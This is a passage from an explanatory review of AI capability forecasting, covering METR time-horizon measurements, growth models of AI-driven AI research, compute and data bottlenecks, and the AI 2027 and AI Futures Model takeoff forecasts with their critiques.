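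Kwa still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the 2030 date it implied for one-month tasks. He never considered any one model's exact horizon the important number. METR has since measured faster progress than either result implies.

### Near the ceiling

Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of METR's January tasks. METR estimates its error bars by drawing random sets of tasks from its list, with repeats, and fitting the curve again each time. When a model has failed only a few long tasks, some of these draws contain hardly any failures, and the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. This is why the interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It covers 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

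The interval for Opus 4.5, from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, overlaps most of the interval for Opus 4.6. But the evidence that Opus 4.6 is better is stronger than the overlap suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would shift both estimates in the same direction.

Near the ceiling, better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. If METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on a short task to a success, the model's estimated horizon would fall by about a quarter. This happens because the fitted curve has only a position and a slope. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

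Adding longer tasks solves the problem for a while, but it is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, and the tasks might be too easy for new models by the time they were ready. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, and they write in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A saturated test can hide a slowdown as easily as an acceleration, so the wide intervals alone aren't a reason to expect either.

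### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI has helped to produce computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, but models still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often, using 544 short questions arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

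The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer test. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass 61% of the groups. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

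The ECI is an index of average scores and a poor guide to consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of the groups and Claude Fable 5.2 only 74%. Consistency is rising, as the earlier versions GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83% and 50%.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual human raters working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. But people and models made different kinds of mistakes. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on vision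 questions. Poor perception is also the main reason for the short horizons on visual computer tasks.

A 50% horizon is nearly useless for some work. Kwa notes that tasks where errors are costly and hard to spot may need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile. If METR's fitted curve is accurate that far from its midpoint, a model's 98% horizon would be about 90 times shorter than its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then be 98% reliable only on tasks shorter than half an hour. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 98% reliability on tasks of a given length almost two years after reaching 50%.

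That calculation extends the curve well beyond the data. According to Kwa, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Unreliability is a bigger obstacle to economic returns than to faster AI research. A researcher can run ten versions of an experiment's code and keep the one that passes the tests, so nine failures may waste only computing power. A bank can send a customer only one statement, and it has to be right. Research loses this advantage when no test can identify the good attempt, such as when the task is to decide which experiment to run.

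### Computing power and algorithms behind the curve

Even a perfect measure of past progress would not show that the forces behind it will last. While horizons grew exponentially, so did the computing power that AI companies used. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and that better algorithms come from experimental compute E:

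Y = F(A · C)

growth rate of A = (λ / β) · growth rate of E

Here λ is how strongly experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation holds once growth has settled down. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = ε · (1 + λ / β) · growth rate of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. A 1% increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent. As long as ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

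Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across the families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They regard the results as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

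They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, a one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend, and a one-month 80% horizon is delayed by seven years. If compute growth halves, each remaining year of progress on the old trend takes two years, so the delay is longer for harder milestones, which need more progress after the slowdown.

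Progress has since been faster than the trend used in the projection, and AI systems may now reach a one-month 50% time horizon before the projected slowdown begins or at about the same time. A slowdown at that time would hardly delay this milestone, but it could still delay later ones, such as a 50% horizon of one working year or a one-month horizon at high reliability.

The model can't be used as evidence against takeoff, because it assumes that research labour doesn't limit progress. In the model, millions of AI researchers would therefore make no difference without more computing power. An appendix gives a version that includes labour, in which growth in labour can make up for part of a compute slowdown. In its original paper, METR also expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

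Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, and one reply adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

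Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although his account may seem to make it less important. If better algorithms come from experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a compute shortage would slow progress even when the final training runs are modest. The contributions of algorithms and computing power also can't be separated cleanly, because many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Part of the apparent gain from a better algorithm therefore comes from having more computing power to run it on. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut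 the computing power needed by a factor of about six at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17. By extrapolation, the factor was about 91 at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017.

The boost from reinforcement learning may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when the reported doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

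Pretraining loss helps to show which stage of training produced a gain in capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, before reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. These gains must have come mostly from later stages of training, which fits the view that reinforcement learning drove the acceleration of 2024 and 2025.

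Progress in pretraining also seems to have sped up since early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If that continues, capabilities could keep growing quickly even after the gains from reinforcement learning fade. But the figures come from one company, which tested the models on text from its own codebase, and the faster period covers less than a year.

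## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Even if AI progress has sped up since 2024, the cause may be fast growth in inputs rather than AI improving AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year over the past decade. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. With this growth, capabilities would rise steeply even if AI had contributed nothing to AI research. Economists use growth models to work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for progress to keep speeding up without more people or hardware.

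### Harder ideas and more researchers

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which new ideas depend on research effort and on the ideas people have already found. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how much it rises in a year, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

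growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, a fixed staff makes shrinking percentage gains. If λ and β are both 1, the staff must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Efficiency can then triple every year if the staff also triples every year. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the line would start to flatten as soon as hiring stopped. Studies of farming, semiconductors, software and AI algorithms all suggest that β is above zero.

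### When the loop sustains itself

AI adds a feedback loop to this model. Let R be total research effort, from people and AI together, and C the capability of the best AI models. Suppose that a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by x percent, and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by c percent. R is then proportional to C^x, and C to A^c. Replacing L with R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λxc − β)

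With human labour and hardware fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λxc is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ / β) · x · c > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The other factors are x, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and c, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

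Suppose the return to research is 1, x is 0.5 and c is 1.4, so their product is 0.7. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises capability by 1.4% and research effort by 0.7%, which produces only another 0.7% gain in efficiency, and the gains keep shrinking with each round. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 23% longer than the one before, whereas with a product of 1.3 each would take 19% less time. The exponents can also change as AI improves, so the condition may stop holding from one year to the next.

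A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If labour and hardware keep growing at a steady rate, the same equations lead to steady growth 1 / (1 − p) times as fast as without the loop, where p is the product. At p = 0.5, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow twice as fast and stay at that rate. During the transition, growth would accelerate, much as it would at the start of an explosion. A doubled pace, such as METR's November assessment found at Anthropic, is therefore compatible with a product below 1.

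Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a closely related threshold from a model with a delay between an improvement and its use in later research. Burtsev concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of compounding. A larger budget can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback loop, and a loop just above the threshold may at first look like ordinary growth. The delay also limits how fast gains can compound. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large and developing a new model takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does in the meantime.

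Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies in Burtsev's model each get back 0.7 of every gain through their own research and each pass on 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they get back 1.1 of every gain, which is above the threshold.

### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put tentative numbers into their condition. When efficiency grows steadily, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples every year, based on language models released up to 2023, and that research effort also triples every year, based on the growth of staff and chips. These rates give a return of 1.

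For c, they use the relationship between training compute and the ECI. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They treat each ECI point as an equal proportional step in capability and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so c is 6.5. The condition becomes

1 · x · 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15

One more ECI point takes about 15% more effective compute. If the return on research effort is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. The loop of AI improving AI therefore sustains itself only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least that much.

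There is almost no direct evidence on x. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. They compare this with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

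x = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors 0.56. For the product to reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort almost twelvefold.

The 9% may be too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. The Anthropic survey also accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points come from a different model. Labour uplift is also larger than the increase in research effort, which depends on experiments as well as labour. If labour makes up a third of research spending and the shares stay constant, a fourfold labour uplift raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

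But the current value of x may also be much higher than its average since early 2025. Suppose the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last four doubled it again. The overall average would still be 9%, but the average over the last four points would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect x to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

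The return to research is uncertain too, partly because companies don't publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI models makes up 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes. The return would then be 0.86, and the threshold would rise to about 18%.

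The estimate of algorithmic progress matters even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed gains of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. The table applies the condition to a range of estimates, assuming research effort triples every year.

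| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Research effort each ECI point must add | Product if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the loop may already be strong enough to sustain itself, even with the same survey result. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of this kind can change by almost a factor of ten under different assumptions. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is below the threshold, and it doesn't rule out that progress will cross the threshold soon.

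### The case for a software-only explosion

The calibration covers AI that helps human researchers, whereas the main argument for an explosion concerns AI that could replace them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers AI that can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the resulting system. They expect AI companies could soon run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. They argue that progress would speed up at once and could keep accelerating through better software, without more chips.

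With full automation, making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so x · c is 1 and the condition depends only on the return to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* shows that growth becomes hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date, if the return is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. This calculation counts only the number of researchers, and the loop would be stronger if the new ones were also smarter.

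Eth and Davidson estimate the return by comparing the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Tadepalli (2026) compares published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4. Other studies have central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates are above 1, but the ranges are wide, such as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision.

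In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust the evidence to account for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter. They expect full automation of AI research to make software progress two to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of eight, and put the chance that progress then accelerates further at about 60%. They estimate that if companies trained the first fully automated AI researcher with 10^28 operations, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient (a little over 13 doublings) before it was as efficient as human learning. They think some improvement beyond the human level is plausible.

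Eth and Davidson acknowledge two obstacles, that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once and that training a new model can take months. But they argue that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so each could take less time as the software improves. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research, so capability could still make a very large jump before growth levels off.

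The estimated return is probably the weakest part of the argument. Estimates that count only researchers credit them with all past progress, although computing power for experiments grew too. In a software-only explosion, labour would multiply while computing power stayed fixed. If past progress depended heavily on growth in computing power, the return to labour alone is lower than these estimates suggest.

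### Efficiency and capability

AI may also be able to do much of AI research long before it can do all of it. Standard growth models handle this period poorly because they assume that enough weak researchers are equivalent to one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could replace the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two determines the rate of progress in the long run. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, companies must spread the same chips over more tasks.

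Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 by comparing an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of its growth to better algorithms. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45.

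Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

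Tadepalli's result is compatible with the product of 0.56. The product describes the loop's recent strength, when people still did most of the research, while Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, after AI has taken over a growing share of tasks. Models that can do ever longer tasks aren't enough for an explosion if the cost of running them falls too slowly, so forecasters should watch that cost too.

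The capability estimate is uncertain because it relies on 96 METR tasks, which aren't a representative sample of AI research, and assumes that an AI model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the growth model can't be used to determine whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

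Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the two initially matter equally and a company increases its labour 100-fold without buying more chips, research effort rises 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it rises only 1.98-fold, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

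If σ and the return to research are both above 1, an explosion is possible. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If researchers need raw computing power, σ is about 2.6, so labour can replace it fairly easily. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the latest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew quickly. On this assumption,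 the same data give a σ of about zero, and extra labour is almost useless without more experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, even though the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies trade such experiments off against labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The higher estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.6 to 0.9 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

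Eth and Davidson's reply, that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need, works only if experiments don't have to grow with the models. If a company always trains its best model on a tenth of its chips, a full-size experiment also takes a tenth of them, however efficient the algorithms are. Small experiments avoid this problem if their results hold at full size. For labour to replace computing power indefinitely, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments.

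### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of computing power could also hold back progress by making new algorithms less useful. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

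When they extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, they could account for a much larger gain, a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The extrapolation goes far beyond the models they trained, the largest of which had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023.

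If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using a few old ideas with more computing power. The measured rate of progress also depends on what the researcher compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same design. Their efficiency advantage over the older networks that Transformers replaced grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so by that measure there is no progress.

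This is a serious problem for a software-only explosion, in which training compute grows slowly by definition. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay generally favourable to the idea of such an explosion, says that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. The return to research would then halve, which "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Halving the return would bring every central estimate in Tadepalli's comparison below 1, including the 1.89 for language models.

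Cunningham and colleagues suggest how progress might continue with a fixed supply of computing power. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, AI researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of it, as some university laboratories do now. But past rates of progress are a poor guide to how fast such a search would go.

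### Data

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of it does, though he also sees signs that new architectures and training methods are starting to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public datasets since 2019. On what they call a naive interpretation of their results, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

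Improvements in data may be hard to repeat. A company can remove the worst pages from its training data only once, and paying experts to demonstrate a skill helps only while they are better at it than the AI. Forethought expects progress to slow once AI passes the level of the best human data, because AI would then have to create better examples itself. New techniques would cause another delay, because AI would have less material to learn about them from. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written so much about it, but nobody would have written about a design that an AI had just invented.

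Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. The growth model supports this if the problems lengthen every step by the same proportion. Making every step take 50% longer doesn't change λ, β, x or c, so each step can still be faster than the one before. But if good data become harder to create with each step beyond the human level, β rises and the acceleration could stop. Forethought assumes that the proportion stays about the same, but there is little evidence for or against that, because AI has exceeded the best human data in only a few areas. Forethought also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, since there are few examples of good research judgement to train on.

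### Growth spurts

An acceleration may also be real but short. AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others, and the other parts will then make up a growing share of the cost. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing.

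Some algorithms are also close to a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks where it can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster, and least on tasks such as designing new architectures. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human labour kept producing improvements.

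Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion for a whole generation of technology. As researchers exhaust an approach, each improvement becomes harder, until the loop falls below the threshold. A new approach could restart it. Compounding might therefore come in bursts, and a forecaster who measured the loop during a burst would overestimate how long the acceleration would last.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

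Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model this by giving narrow capability, C₁, and broad capability, C₂, separate places in the loop. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency becomes

(return to research) · (elasticity of research effort to C₁) · (elasticity of C₁ to efficiency) > 1

Broad capability doesn't appear in it, because only narrow capability feeds back into research.

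How fast broad capability grows depends on how much of the progress in algorithms carries over to it:

growth rate of C₂ = (elasticity of C₂ to efficiency) · (growth rate of efficiency)

If algorithmic efficiency starts to grow twice as fast but each gain adds half as much broad capability as before, broad capability grows at the same rate as before. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen because practical work often lacks the data and clear tests that make it easy to train AI on programming. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend to mathematics and other software, so it would have some economic effect, but a very uneven one. This version of the model also holds hardware and data fixed, so it omits the separate loop in which AI revenue pays for more of both.

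Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress, because an AI that is good only at research could discover a method that lets models learn new work from very few examples. Forethought considers this likely and points out that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. For example, the same learning method has produced programs that mastered chess and Go, though a program trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, developed for text, also works for images and sound.

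With such a method, companies might not need much data for each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It expects that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although firms may refuse to share their data and employees may resist training their replacements. The estimate assumes that AI can already learn a job from about as little experience as a person needs. Forethought is unsure how much language models have improved at this, and with today's methods 300 years of recordings would be far too little.

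## Forecasts that date the takeoff, and their record so far

Growth models give the conditions for a takeoff but no date. To get a date, a forecaster names an ability that would trigger the takeoff, such as doing the work of an AI company's researchers, decides where that ability lies on a measured scale, and works out when the trend will reach that point. Placing the ability on the scale is the hardest part, because nobody knows which test result would show that AI has it.

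### From a time horizon to a date

The best-known attempt to date the takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, dates the start of that takeoff by the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

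One of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, initially doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks. Eli Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work. They gave a little under half the weight to steady exponential growth and about as much to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table uses their central values and counts 2,000 working hours to a year.

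| | Six-week threshold (10 doublings) | Ten-year threshold (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months (start of 2029) | 73 months (spring 2031) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months (September 2027) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

The full simulation added some months for the AI to become cheap and subtracted more for the help that AI would give researchers along the way. But the table already shows how much the result depends on the assumed curve. Raising the threshold by a factor of 80 delays the date by more than two years on the steady curve but by only eight months on the accelerating one.

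The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of day-long AI research tasks. The forecasters then estimated, mostly by judgement, how long it would take to get from a system that can do those tasks to one that can do the real work of an AI company. One reader objected that forecasts of this kind tend to be too early, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed.

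### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which produces nearly the same forecast almost regardless of the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, wherever the horizon starts. Another reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and its median moved only to 2035. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the same change would have added 13 years to every date.

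titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 15 minutes and the 10% as exact, although the first has wide error bars and the second was a guess. They had defended the 10% partly by suggesting that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, especially for AI that learns from examples. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, but there are far fewer examples of how to do a year's work. Another of their arguments pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a reason to expect acceleration. But if older models waited longer for release, progress between training dates was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

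The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding errors. Fixing a mistake in how the simulation handled AI's help with research moved the date nine months later. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters replied that shifts of this size are normal in a young field, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone.

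They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that longer tasks depend increasingly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a very long project needs little more skill to manage one twice as long.

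The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends or how sharply. Horizons could double at a steady rate for another ten years before growth speeds up sharply. The forecasters had to choose a number, and under their own central values, the choice between 10% and zero moves the date by 16 months at the lower threshold and by three years at the higher one.

### The AI Futures Model

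In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The new milestone, the "automated coder", is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The model also covers progress from the automated coder to superintelligence.

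The model's forecast is most sensitive to the "doubling difficulty growth factor", the ratio of the growth in effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon to that needed for the doubling before. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth as long as effective compute itself grows exponentially, and a factor of 0.9 gives the curve that titotal criticised. If the next doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 64 months at a factor of 1.1, compared with 40 at a factor of 1. Kwa, who accepts the argument for an eventually infinite horizon, pointed out that this setting alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. One of the model's authors replied that a factor of exactly 1 gives 2035 with their own values for the other settings.

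How long the takeoff lasts after that depends mostly on how much "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) AI gains each time effective training compute doubles. Nobody has measured this well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expected 1.5 years between the automated coder and superintelligence, and Lifland expected two. Both had shortened the model's estimate for reasons outside the model.

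In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements explain part of this change. After METR released its enlarged task set, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

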